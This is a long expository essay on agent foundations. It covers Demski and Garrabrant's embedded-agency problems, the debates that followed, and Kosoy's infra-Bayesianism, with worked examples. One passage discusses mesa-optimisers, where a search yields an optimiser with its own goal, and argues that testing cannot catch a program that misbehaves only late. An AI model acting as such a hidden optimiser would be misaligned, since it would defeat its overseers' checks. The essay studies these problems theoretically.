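By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, it can prove $P$. Let $P$ be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". Suppose that a proof of $P$ exists. The agent finds it and takes the 5. That makes $P$ true, because the agent does get 5, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. The agent can prove all this about itself, so it can prove $P$, and it takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Its claim about the 10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs also fails. Once it is certain that it will not take the 10, calculating the expected value of taking it involves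 dividing zero by zero.

The obvious repairs don't solve the problem. An agent that checks short proofs first takes the 10, but in a universe that behaves identically and is harder to predict, the shortest proof is a spurious one. Uncertainty doesn't help much either, since an agent 95 percent sure that it faces this choice can make the same mistake when reasoning about the case where it does. Epsilon-exploration makes the agent occasionally take every action, at moments it cannot foresee, so that it learns what each one leads to. But this teaches it the results of acting unpredictably, which can differ from the results of taking the same action predictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might escape the interviewer and be profitable, whereas a habit of stealing would cost the applicant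 the job.

Other agents' predictions also affect how an agent should use information. In another of their examples, Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, under a scoring rule that makes honesty his best policy, and Alice pays $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents. But if she shows every low card, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she pays a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. Never showing a card costs 25 cents. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, tells Alice to follow the policy she would have chosen before the draw. This requires her earlier self to anticipate every situation and choose among policies, which far outnumber actions. With two actions and ten possible observations,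 there are 1,024 policies.

### Models, successors and parts

An embedded agent cannot anticipate every possibility, so it must sometimes think of new ones. It also has trouble with those it has already thought of. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If an agent starts with a computable prior over mathematics and updates on each theorem it proves, no hypothesis in its class is correct, and its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling. The agent's own model can also alter what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of an unfinished road whose builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong.

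Giving up Bayes's rule also creates conflict between an agent's choices over time. According to the classical argument for the rule, any other way of updating makes an agent's earlier choices work against its later ones, at least slightly. Embedded agents therefore tend to come into conflict with their later selves, which Demski and Garrabrant treat as part of the environment, no different in kind from successors built from scratch. Vingean reflection means trusting a later self or successor without knowing exactly what it will do. Standard decision theory can't describe this kind of trust, because it assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and such an agent could predict every move of a later self it knew to be rational. In models based on proofs, Löb's theorem is again an obstacle, since it implies that an agent that trusts its later self because it trusts its own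 reasoning is inconsistent. An agent that trusts its later self without a reason may postpone a task forever, since it can always do the task later.

Successors also need to know what their makers want, and any measure of this is subject to Goodhart's law. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail when it is optimized. It may be only partly related to the goal, so a basketball team that picks players by height alone will be disappointed on average. It may track the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. It may be correlated with the goal without causing it, as carrying an umbrella is with rain. An adversary may also manipulate it. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the damage in extreme cases by choosing at random from the best fraction $f$ of a trusted range of actions. If the measure is off by $c$ on average over that range, the chosen action is overrated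 by at most $c/f$ on average. With $c = 0.02$, this bound is 0.2 when choosing from the top tenth and 2 when choosing from the top hundredth. Demski and Garrabrant object that nobody has said where the trusted range comes from, and that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

The same trouble can start inside the agent. A search through a rich enough space may find a solution that is an optimiser with its own goal. Evolution selected organisms for reproduction, yet they want many other things, and humans have come to understand evolution and sometimes manipulate it. Testing gives little protection. Suppose a searcher wants a program that prints only 1s, because a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and it cannot understand the code. Among the programs of length $L$ that eventually print a 0, let $BB(L)$ be the longest delay before the first 0.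 To be certain a program is safe, the searcher would have to watch it print $BB(L)$ 1s, and this number grows faster than any computable function of $L$. Averaging over all programs of that length doesn't help, because their number grows only exponentially, so $BB(L)$ divided by it still outgrows every computable function.

### One mystery or several

Demski and Garrabrant hold that all of these are parts of one problem, and their main evidence is that each group leads to the next. Updateless decisions need a model that foresees every possibility. An agent whose model is small enough to fit inside it has to update, which can put it in conflict with its later selves. If a small agent tries to become more capable by running many copies of itself, it may start a search that works against it. Avoiding the umbrella mistake requires the right counterfactuals, which brings the argument back to decision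 theory.

Demski and Garrabrant also explain why a better approximation to the dualistic theory would not be enough. They accept that studying a model nobody could run, such as AIXI, can help us understand practical systems. But they think AIXI helps explain only the part of real agency that resembles Bayesian updating over a nearly adequate set of hypotheses, and that embedded agents face several problems of a different kind. Game theory can handle a world full of agents, but only by giving agents special treatment, which they consider almost as bad as dualism. Reflective oracles remove the special treatment but still assume unlimited computing power.

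This argument shows that the problems are connected, but not that they have one cause, and a list of failed repairs cannot rule out a better repair. The survey gives some support to a narrower diagnosis, because realizability also matters to other problems on its list. Exploration teaches an agent good counterfactuals only if its hypothesis class contains the truth. Bayesian estimates correct for a noisy measure, as in the basketball example, but they are trustworthy only under the same condition. Demski's 2020 expansion of the survey strengthened this pattern. *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* records that he withdrew a claim that Bayesian estimates fully solved the problem of noisy measures, and that he added realizability to the discussions of the umbrella mistake and of logical uncertainty.

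The five-and-ten problem is evidence against the view that the problems of embedded agency reduce to learning theory without realizability. Its agent knows the universe exactly, so no missing hypothesis explains its mistake. Demski and Garrabrant chose the example to show that the confusion remains even with this knowledge. Kosoy, who thinks one obstacle lies behind most of the puzzles, has to explain this case too.

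Garrabrant gave a more modest account of the survey's purpose in a comment on *Embedded Agents*, its opening part. He called embedded agency a refactoring of agent foundations, MIRI's earlier research programme on how to align AI systems with human interests. The problems were mostly the same, but MIRI had earlier presented them as things worth understanding for the sake of alignment, while the survey presented them as parts of one mystery about the world. He compared this research to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Engineers plan a safe system and look for flaws in the plan, whereas his group tried to accumulate understanding until the problem looked easier. He thought this approach was more likely to help if advanced AI was still far off. On this account, the "one mystery" is partly a way of organising research, and it could be useful for that even if the problems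 turned out to need several solutions.

### Whether an ideal can guide a practical agent

Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of rational belief that would be as firm a foundation for embedded agents as Bayesianism is for dualistic ones. In November 2018, a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist objected that such theories cannot apply to embedded agents. The objection began as a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, the survey's part on world models, and became a post, *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*

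Let $S$ be the set of strategies that an agent could carry out in practice. Theories of ideal rationality usually recommend searching all of $S$ and either following the strategy that works best on the evidence so far or taking an average weighted by performance. This rule does as well as the best strategy in $S$, but it is usually too demanding to belong to $S$. Universal induction uses an uncomputable rule to combine computable predictors. In logical induction, the traders are efficient, but the market algorithm may be slower than all of them. Any agent that someone builds carries out a single strategy in $S$. If it averages over models or prefers simple ones, it does so as part of that strategy, and the ideal theory adds only the benefit of doing these things in ways no real agent can. nostalgebraist thought it misleading to say that good agents approximate the ideal. A strong chess player,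 for example, is one of the people consulted under the rule "consult every chess player and weight their moves by past success", not an approximation of that rule.

One reader pointed out that the ideal way to play chess, searching every line to the end of the game, is infeasible, but that searching a few moves ahead and roughly evaluating the result is enough to play decent chess. nostalgebraist answered that an optimum can have many approximations, just as many infinite sums converge to $\pi$. Only some of these sums are accurate after a few terms, so being a shortened version of the ideal cannot explain why a method works. Another reader cited neural architecture search, a practical technique that samples and tests neural network designs. nostalgebraist replied that practical lore usually comes before the ideal, as Occam's razor came before universal induction, and that nobody derived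 neural networks from Bayesian principles.

With reflective oracles, the Bayesian mixture belongs to its own class, so $R$ is in $S$. nostalgebraist had thought the papers on these oracles were about game theory, but conceded that they were very relevant. However, a theory for agents as powerful as the ideal still differs from a theory for agents of arbitrarily low power. The theory of AIXI with a reflective oracle explains why that agent is well designed, but it doesn't show whether a given robot is.

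The objection counts against theories that put every feasible strategy into $S$. nostalgebraist's solution is to make $S$ small enough that some feasible rule lies outside it, as ordinary learning theory often does. For example, the learner with two coins combines two predictors using only a few multiplications per toss, and it is different from both. A regret bound for a limited class applies to a real agent if the algorithm that achieves it runs in a reasonable time. So the objection doesn't rule out foundations for embedded agents, but they must account for the computation required, which AIXI ignores and logical induction accounts for only in the traders.

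### A single decision or a long run of them

Even an agent that meets this condition will make mistakes, so a theory needs a criterion for when those mistakes are compatible with rationality. Demski discussed this in 2019 with John Wentworth, who became interested in agents because he wanted to describe organisms, neural networks and markets. Wentworth pictured the simplest embedded agent as a box around a finite part of a huge circuit that represents the universe. The box takes in information, performs some computation and outputs one decision.

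Demski preferred to picture an agent as a flow through a fluid. An agent that cannot work out all the consequences of its beliefs may not yet have learned how to react to its situation, so one should not expect any single decision to be correct. A theory can instead require that the agent tend to improve over time, provided that nothing kills it first. His model was logical induction, whose probabilities break the laws of probability on any given day but get steadily better. He also argued that the standard approach neglects the role of learning in decisions, because it specifies the agent's problem but not how the agent came to face it.

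Wentworth accepted that a full theory must cover agents that learn, and that robust delegation is central to it, but he thought a theory of one-shot agency should come first. Researchers could then use the theory of learning to ask which processes produce effective one-shot agents. His example was cats, which learn a little, live a short time and never converge to anything optimal. People recognised that cats have goals, and found out what some of those goals are, long before anyone knew about evolution. Demski conceded that a theory of long-run learning avoids finite problems, which is why he had sometimes called it the easy version and one-shot rationality the hard one. But he thought progress on the dynamic picture was more likely, because researchers had already studied the static one much more.

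In September 2019, Wentworth's *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* traced many of their disagreements to different aims. Designing an ideal agent requires finding one design with strong properties, while describing existing agents requires showing what all agents with certain weaker but realistic properties have in common. Logical induction was a major step towards the first aim but helps little with the second, since bacteria and cats probably contain no logical inductors. A later essay, *Normative vs descriptive models of agency*, makes the same distinction. It puts the survey, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism on the normative side, which it sums up as a search for an embedded AIXI, and Wentworth's work on the descriptive side.

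In the exchange, Demski argued essentially as a learning theorist would. He judged an agent by how it improves, provided that nothing kills it, and this proviso corresponds to the condition in regret bounds that excludes traps. He also largely agreed with Kosoy that treating MIRI's decision puzzles as repeated problems can solve them, although he didn't want designers to have to train an agent on each puzzle. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about what to give up. Demski wants to explain things people seem to do easily, such as estimating how likely an unproved statement of arithmetic is, and he accepts that the resulting models may be infeasible. Kosoy wants a provable guarantee first.

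The expanded 2020 survey lists both authors and keeps the original conclusion. It ends by calling embedded agency a central mystery and suggesting that researchers still have the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is. Demski's later work with two game theorists continues the approach he had defended to Wentworth. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object that the dominant theories of rational choice assume agents can perform every computation relevant to a decision. They propose a standard of rationality for agents with limited computing power who learn over a series of decisions.

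## Kosoy's claim that one obstacle lies behind most of the puzzles

Kosoy first set out her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, in 2018, the year Demski and Garrabrant published their survey. She started from four flaws in AIXI. It is dualistic, and it is exposed to traps, or irreversible mistakes. It has no guarantee of performing well in a world that contains a second AIXI, a flaw she called irreflexivity. It also seems to choose badly when something in its environment predicts its choices. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing a thousand.

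Kosoy thought that irreflexivity was a key flaw. An agent's hypotheses have to be easier to compute than the agent, while the universe is harder to compute than the agent. Enlarging the hypothesis class doesn't help, because using a larger class takes a more complex agent. She concluded that some hypotheses must leave part of the environment unspecified. This would also help with predictors, since a predictor is a part of the environment that the agent cannot simulate. Her working hypothesis was that solving irreflexivity would mostly solve or dissolve decision theory, with help from a theory of how agents learn values and a theory of agents that modify themselves.

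By 2021 her position was stronger. On the AXRP podcast, she called embedded agency "closely related to non-realizability" and described an agent's reasoning about itself as a special case of non-realizability. The interviewer summed up infra-Bayesianism, her theory of hypotheses that describe the world only in part, as offering good results when the true world is outside the agent's class of hypotheses and good choices when something predicts the agent. Kosoy replied that the second was a special case of the first. If a predictor has an exact model of the agent, the agent cannot have an exact model of the predictor, because that would include an exact model of itself. She added that logical uncertainty was in some sense the same problem phrased differently, since it too comes from limited computing power.

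Kosoy's argument has three steps, each open to objections. First, an agent can use a hypothesis only if computing it takes less computation than the agent itself. Second, the world contains the agent, and often other agents just as capable. Therefore, the true world takes too much computation to be among the agent's hypotheses.

### Whether a usable hypothesis must be cheap

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 status report, Kosoy explains why an agent's hypotheses must take little compute to simulate. To approximate the ideal Bayesian policy, an agent typically must be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in its prior. If it can feasibly do that, it can usually simulate the hypothesis too. One exception is a machine that pays a dollar for every press of a green button while its screen shows digits that no feasible program could predict. No agent can simulate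 this environment exactly, but the best policy is obviously to keep pressing the button.

Vinayak Pathak, who has published on learning theory, used this point to object to the whole argument. In his example of a machine that scores networks, the learner can find out with one query which of two infeasible functions is at work. He concluded that how hard it is to compute individual hypotheses cannot be what makes a class hard to learn, and that the right measure must describe the class as a whole. In the theory of classification, for example, the amount of data a learner needs depends on the VC dimension, which reflects how many different behaviours a class can produce, regardless of how much computation each one takes.

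Pathak acknowledged that his example uses an unusual definition of learning. His learner only has to identify the function. It could not predict the score of a new network with a thousand points, because it could not compute the answer even after identifying the function. An agent has to act on what it learns, so the computation a hypothesis requires matters again when the agent looks for a good policy. Kosoy's first step therefore holds in a weaker form. To use a hypothesis, the agent must be able to find a good policy for it, which usually, but not always, means being able to simulate the hypothesis.

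### Whether an agent can hold its own description

On AXRP, Kosoy said that an agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. Demski and Garrabrant's argument about Emmy is similar. If this is a claim about length, it is false. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. It consists of a stored text and some instructions. The text spells out the instructions, and the instructions print the text twice, once as data and once as instructions. A program can use the same method to obtain its full description and then use it in any further computation.

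An agent's code can likewise contain a complete description of a world that contains the agent. The description doesn't have to include the agent's code itself, because any program that behaves the same way will do. Programs with the same behaviour can differ greatly in length, so an agent's code can be longer than the shortest description of its world. The agent in the five-and-ten problem already has a complete description of its world.

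But a quine does not give the agent time to work out what the description implies. If an agent chose its actions by running its model of the world to the end, the model would run the agent, which would run the model again, and none of these computations would finish. If the agent can use a million operations per decision, simulating it step by step takes at least a million, which leaves none for simulating the rest of the world or comparing two actions. Another reason Kosoy gave is that a person who hears a prediction of what they will do can do the opposite. This defeats a predictor only if the agent learns the prediction before acting and is inclined to defy it.

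In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy separates description from computation by proposing agents that can run programs and learn from the results. Such an agent can hold the short hypothesis that the external world behaves according to a certain program, even if it could never run that program to the end. As long as the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly, apart from its uncertainty about computations. The non-realizability is then in its beliefs about computations, because no computable agent can have the whole truth about what programs do. This supports Kosoy's remark that logical uncertainty is the same problem in other words. It also shows that an agent may lack the truth either because it has no description of the world or because it has no time to work out what the description implies.

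### Whether being embedded puts the truth out of reach

A hypothesis in reinforcement learning only has to link percepts to actions, and need not describe whatever chooses the actions. A robot alone in a warehouse is physically part of the warehouse, but the rule linking its motor commands to its camera images may be simple. The robot's own complexity matters only if its internal workings affect its percepts by some route other than its actions, for example if somebody reads its memory or predicts its moves. Kosoy noted in 2018 that reinforcement learning leaves out such side effects of running the agent's program. An agent can therefore be part of the world and still have a true hypothesis within its reach. For real agents, the truth is out of reach mainly because the world is full of other things that are too complicated to model.

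Whether another agent is too complicated for a learner to model depends on the learner's resources. Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that a more powerful agent can have a weaker one among its hypotheses. According to a note in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a learner with enough computing power could have a human mind in its hypothesis class while the world at large remained far outside it. An algorithm that works only under realizability could then learn to imitate a person, and the imitation could reason well about a world that the algorithm could not model directly.

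Averaging over many hypotheses does not bring the truth back into the hypothesis class either. Kosoy argued on AXRP that an average of easily computed probability distributions is itself a single easily computed distribution, so a Bayesian agent is certain that the world is easy to compute. Demski and Garrabrant had rejected a similar description of AIXI as a predictor. The two positions are compatible because Demski and Garrabrant relied on a loss bound that does not cover actions, and Kosoy wants guarantees about actions.

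The converse of Kosoy's argument also fails, because dualistic agents can face non-realizability too. The learner with two coins stood entirely outside its environment and had no effect on it, yet its hypothesis class did not contain the truth. Embedded agents face the problem almost everywhere because their computing power is limited.

### What "reduces" can mean

The weakest version of the claim that embedded agency reduces to non-realizability is that an embedded agent generally cannot have the true world among its hypotheses. The argument supports this well for agents with realistic computing power, but does not prove it for every agent that is part of its world.

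A much stronger claim is that solving learning without realizability would solve the problems of embedded agency. Kosoy came closest to this when she told the AXRP interviewer that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" that MIRI had written about in decision theory. She immediately narrowed this to a very large class of them, and later described a condition that excludes some, including a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see into both boxes. Her claim also covered only decision puzzles, not everything on Demski and Garrabrant's list.

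Kosoy's claim was also about one particular theory, infra-Bayesianism. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out three approaches to learning without realizability: infra-Bayesianism, guarantees that hold only for priors favouring simple hypotheses, and agnostic learning. Kosoy writes that she doesn't see how to get her results about predictors from the other two, nor her theory of agents that give their own viewpoint no special status. A satisfactory theory of agnostic reinforcement learning would solve non-realizable learning, in one good sense, but could leave these puzzles unsolved. Her solutions depend on what her hypotheses can express, and a guarantee for misspecified learners would not be enough to produce them.

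Non-realizability is also only one problem among several in the 2023 report, where Kosoy starts again from AIXI and lists five key problems with it or with our understanding of it. The last column of the table gives the closest entries in Demski and Garrabrant's survey, though the match is rough.

| Key problem | What goes wrong | Closest problems in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Limited computation | AIXI is uncomputable, and the priors that agents can use efficiently are too poor to describe the real world | Logical uncertainty |
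| Guarantees for each environment | Traps, password games and non-realizability each stand in the way of good regret bounds | Realizability, or grain of truth |
| Value ontology | An agent may care about things it never observes, such as how many people have malaria | Ontological crises |
| Cartesian privilege | AIXI prefers simple descriptions of its own percepts, while science prefers simple laws for the whole world | Naturalized induction, anthropic reasoning |
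| Descriptive theory of agents | No theory identifies which systems are agents and what they want | Value loading, mesa-optimizers |

Non-realizability is thus one of three obstacles within one of the five problems. Kosoy also complains that people often conflate her agenda with infra-Bayesianism, which she considers only one notable part of it. A reviewer later judged that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* was still the best overview of the programme.

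Password games show that learning can fail even when the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class and no mistake is irreversible. In Kosoy's example, an agent gets a reward only after entering the right password of $n$ binary digits at a terminal, and a wrong attempt sends it back to the beginning. Ideally, regret would grow only moderately with the length of the environment's shortest description and the time needed to get from one state to another. Here both grow only in proportion to $n$, but the agent can do no better than try the $2^n$ possible passwords, which takes about half a million attempts on average for 20 digits. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random rather than as something to be learned, so that a good regret bound does not require the agent to discover it.

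The lack of a descriptive theory has even less to do with non-realizability. AIXI describes what an ideal agent would do, given a goal. A descriptive theory would start from a system and work out whether it is an agent and what its goal is, which is close to what Wentworth wanted for bacteria and cats. This is difficult because every policy is perfect for some goal. A rock, for example, is ideally suited to the goal of behaving exactly like that rock. Kosoy's tentative measure of agency therefore penalizes goals with long descriptions, so a policy scores well if it pursues a goal that takes far fewer bits to describe than the policy does. A goal that rewards the policy for being itself takes about as many bits as the policy, so it adds almost nothing to the score. The measure also applies to AIXI, whose environment may be fully realizable.

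### Learning theory with further ingredients

Kosoy's writing from 2018 and 2023 fits a third sense of "reduces", in which the methods of learning theory are enough to solve the problems of embedded agency once researchers add further ingredients. In 2018 she hoped this work would lead to an optimality condition, a regret bound that could serve as a rigorous definition of intelligence. On this reading, she can explain the five-and-ten problem without appealing to a missing hypothesis. If an agent faces the two bills repeatedly and can try both, it only has to learn that each bill is worth its face value, which is an easy and fully realizable problem. The paradox disappears because the agent learns the consequences of its actions instead of deriving them from proofs about its own program. Kosoy made a similar point about Newcomb's problem in 2018. If AIXI plays it many times, it learns that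 the million appears when it leaves the second box behind, although its choice does not physically put the money there.

The claim that learning theory's methods suffice risks becoming too broad to test. When Kosoy published the agenda in 2018, a reader objected that humanity avoids disasters such as nuclear war by thinking ahead, and that reinforcement learning describes only a fragment of this. Kosoy replied that she used "reinforcement learning" to mean anything designed to perform well, in some sense, when the environment is uncertain. The reader pointed out that this includes every Bayesian agent. If learning theory is that broad, the claim rules out very little.

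Kosoy did commit herself to a narrower requirement, that an agent be effective in all or most environments of a suitable kind. One of her reasons was that human intelligence evolved in a fairly restricted environment, but people went on to succeed in very different ones, which would be easier to explain if intelligence came with such a guarantee. Another was that a feasible algorithm can approach the Bayesian ideal for some classes of environments without traps, while she suspected that this was impossible in general.

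The reader preferred to give the agent a good prior and drop the guarantee. Evolution tries many simple priors, so it could have found one that suits our world without any guarantee for others. Kosoy answered that a Bayesian agent with a simple prior can do very badly in a particular world, because it may wrongly fear an action and so never try it. The reader conceded that someone still has to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe, because Bayesian theory alone doesn't imply it, but did not expect learning theory to produce an algorithm that people would be happy to trust with large decisions.

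## Infra-Bayesianism from 2020: learning with hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy's 2017 forecaster could learn one regularity of its world and stay ignorant of the rest, but it only made predictions. In August 2020 she and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, began to publish a theory of action built on the same idea. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the aim as an agent that behaves well whenever its environment has some easily computed property it can exploit, however complicated the environment is otherwise. They call the theory infra-Bayesianism and add "infra" to the name of each concept they generalise, so an infradistribution replaces a probability distribution. They had planned a short write-up of Kosoy's posts on incomplete models, but the mathematics did not work, and the theory they developed instead took five months.

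### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. For a single coin toss, it is an interval for the probability of heads, say from 0.3 to 0.45. A Bayesian who is unsure of the probability averages over the possibilities and ends up with one number, while an agent with a credal set leaves the probability open within the interval. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy took the idea from imprecise probability, an established field with uses in mathematical economics, and on AXRP she described the connection to reinforcement learning as the main novelty.

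The agent gives each policy the lowest expected reward that any distribution in its credal set $C$ allows, and chooses the policy for which this figure is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[\text{reward}]$$

This is the maximin rule, and Murphy is the imaginary adversary who picks the minimising distribution. The agent need not believe that Murphy exists. If nobody is working against it, it will do at least as well as the worst case it calculated.

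Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if the coin lands heads and another pays a dollar if it lands tails. With the interval above, the heads ticket has a worst-case value of 30 cents and the tails ticket 55 cents, but someone who holds both is sure of a dollar. Ordinary expected values would add up to the full dollar, while these worst-case values add up to 15 cents less, which is the width of the interval. The worst-case values would be the same if the set contained only the interval's two end points, because the minimum of an average lies at an extreme. This is why the theory can assume that its sets are convex.

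Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Appel and Kosoy now recommend to newcomers over their own posts, opens with a wager that shows what the rule protects against. Omega, a being with great powers of prediction, picks one of two yes-or-no questions. The answer to each is yes with probability one half. The player may answer or decline to play. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with whether he will be right. Each bet then seems to be worth 5 cents, so he plays. But Omega asks whichever question Bob will get wrong. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he expects to gain

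$$0.25 \times 1.10 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475$$

dollars a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way in which Omega's choice could depend on the answers. Whatever bets she plans, some distribution in the set makes her lose on average, so she declines. Bob could also have escaped by thinking of the hypothesis that Omega picks against him, whereas Ingrid only had to leave the choice open. She pays for this if Omega in fact picks at random, because she then passes up 5 cents a round.

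### A rule about every second toss

The alternating coin shows how an agent can earn money with an incomplete hypothesis. Before each toss, the agent may bet one dollar at even odds on heads or tails, or abstain. Its hypothesis is that every even-numbered toss is the opposite of the toss before it, and it leaves the odd-numbered tosses unconstrained. The credal set contains every distribution over infinite sequences under which the even-numbered tosses follow this rule.

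The agent can abstain on each odd toss and then bet on the opposite of what it has just seen. This wins a dollar on every even toss, whatever Murphy does. No policy can guarantee more. Murphy is free to make the odd tosses fair, so bets on them gain nothing on average, and an even toss can never pay more than a dollar. The guaranteed value after an even number $T$ of tosses is therefore exactly

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[\text{winnings}] = \frac{T}{2}$$

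or one dollar every two tosses. On the real sequence, which alternates forever, the agent has $50 after 100 tosses. The Bayesian learner with two biased coins, if it starts with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 and always bets on the side it thinks likelier, has lost $100.

A Bayesian can include the same rule in a hypothesis only by adding some claim about the odd tosses, and if that claim is false, the Bayesian may discard a true rule. Suppose the learner's class contains the two coins and a third hypothesis, in which the even tosses obey the rule and the odd ones land tails 95 percent of the time. The third hypothesis gives each pair of real tosses a probability of 0.05, while each coin gives it 0.09. The odds against the third hypothesis grow by a factor of 1.8 with every pair, and by a factor of more than 350 after ten pairs. The learner therefore discards a rule that would have made it money.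 If the hypothesis had treated the odd tosses as fair, it would have given each pair a probability of 0.5, and the learner would have come to favor it over the coins. The partial hypothesis avoids this problem because it makes no claim about the odd tosses.

### Laws and regret

In general the environment reacts to the agent, so a hypothesis has to cover what happens under each policy. A set of environments seems the natural choice, but it contains redundant information. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and a lamp then turns red or green. In one environment the lamp always turns red, and in another it always turns green. In a third it turns red after the left button and green after the right. If the first two are already in the set, adding the third changes nothing for an agent that chooses without randomising, because whichever button it presses, the third environment behaves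 like one of the others. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore use a function from policies to sets of distributions over histories. They called it a belief function, and later work calls it a law. Writing $\Lambda(\pi)$ for the credal set that the law $\Lambda$ assigns to policy $\pi$, the value of the policy over $T$ steps is

$$V_T(\pi,\Lambda) = \min_{\mu \in \Lambda(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

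Infra-Bayesian regret compares this with the best value that any policy could guarantee under the same law:

$$R_T(\pi,\Lambda) = \max_{\pi'} V_T(\pi',\Lambda) - V_T(\pi,\Lambda)$$

If every credal set contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary definition of regret. A class of laws is learnable if one learning method makes the regret per step shrink to zero for every law in the class. The true environment need not be in the class, as long as it obeys one of the laws. The agent then earns, on average, at least what that law guarantees minus the regret.

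For example, a class might contain two laws. Under one, every even toss is the opposite of the toss before it, and under the other, every even toss matches the toss before it. An agent can abstain on the first two tosses, see which law they fit, and then use that law to bet on every later even toss. Under either law it gives up one dollar compared with an agent that knew the law from the start. Its regret is 1 after ten tosses and still 1 after a million, although it never learns to predict the odd tosses.

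David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, proves learnability for a bandit version of the problem, in which each slot machine has a credal set of payout distributions instead of fixed odds. Murphy can choose a new distribution from the set at every pull. He knows the gambler's whole policy, so he may make a machine pay well for a while to mislead him. The gambler mostly plays the machine with the best average so far and tries the others more and more rarely. Murphy cannot keep any machine's average below the minimum its credal set guarantees. If he lets the favourite's average fall below the highest of these guarantees, the gambler moves to a better machine. In the long run, the gambler's average payout is therefore at least the highest guarantee, whatever Murphy does.

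Laws can also carry prior weights, as ordinary hypotheses do. The agent then takes the worst case within each law and the average across laws:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i w_i\, V_T(\pi,\Lambda_i)$$

The agent thus gives probabilities to its laws but not to the distributions that a single law allows. Kosoy noted that these two levels of uncertainty can be combined into a single credal set, which contains every distribution obtained by choosing one distribution from each law and averaging them with the prior weights.

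### How separate updates break a plan

An agent with a credal set could choose its entire policy at the start and follow it, but most theories of rational agents let the agent revise its beliefs as it learns and choose again. The obvious way to revise a credal set is to apply Bayes's rule to each distribution in it. Updating this way can make the agent act against its own plan, because the worst case after an observation may differ from the worst case before it.

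Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It considers two environments, with Knightian uncertainty between them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin shows tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. The agent doesn't randomise, so it has four policies.

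| Says when the coin shows heads | Says when the coin shows tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is always to say "tails". Suppose the coin then shows heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so Bayes's rule leaves both in the set. Now "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to keep to its plan. Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. The agent would plan to say "heads" a quarter of the time when it sees heads, but after the update it would prefer to say it half the time.

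The update has discarded what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Saying "tails" in that case contributes 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Once the agent adds these amounts back, "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

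The right choice depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch. If it had bound itself to say "heads" when the coin showed tails, that branch would contribute 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. "Heads" would then have a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads". An agent that updates in this way is dynamically consistent, meaning that after an observation, it prefers the action it had previously wanted itself to take in that case.

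### Infradistributions and the update rule

To keep such accounts, the agent has to store each element of its belief as a pair $(m,b)$ instead of just a distribution. Here $m$ is a distribution multiplied by the probability it gave to the observations so far, without rescaling to a total of 1, and $b$ is the expected reward from branches that did not occur. In the example, COPY becomes a pair with total weight 0.5 and $b = 0.5$, and REVERSE HEADS a pair with total weight 0.5 and $b = 0.25$. The weights matter when the observation was more likely in some environments than in others, since an environment in which it had a probability of 1 percent should have little influence on what the agent does next.

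An infradistribution is a closed convex set $H$ of such pairs that meets some technical conditions. If $f$ gives the reward, between 0 and 1, for each possible outcome, the value of $f$ is

$$h(f) = \min_{(m,b) \in H} \big( m(f) + b \big)$$

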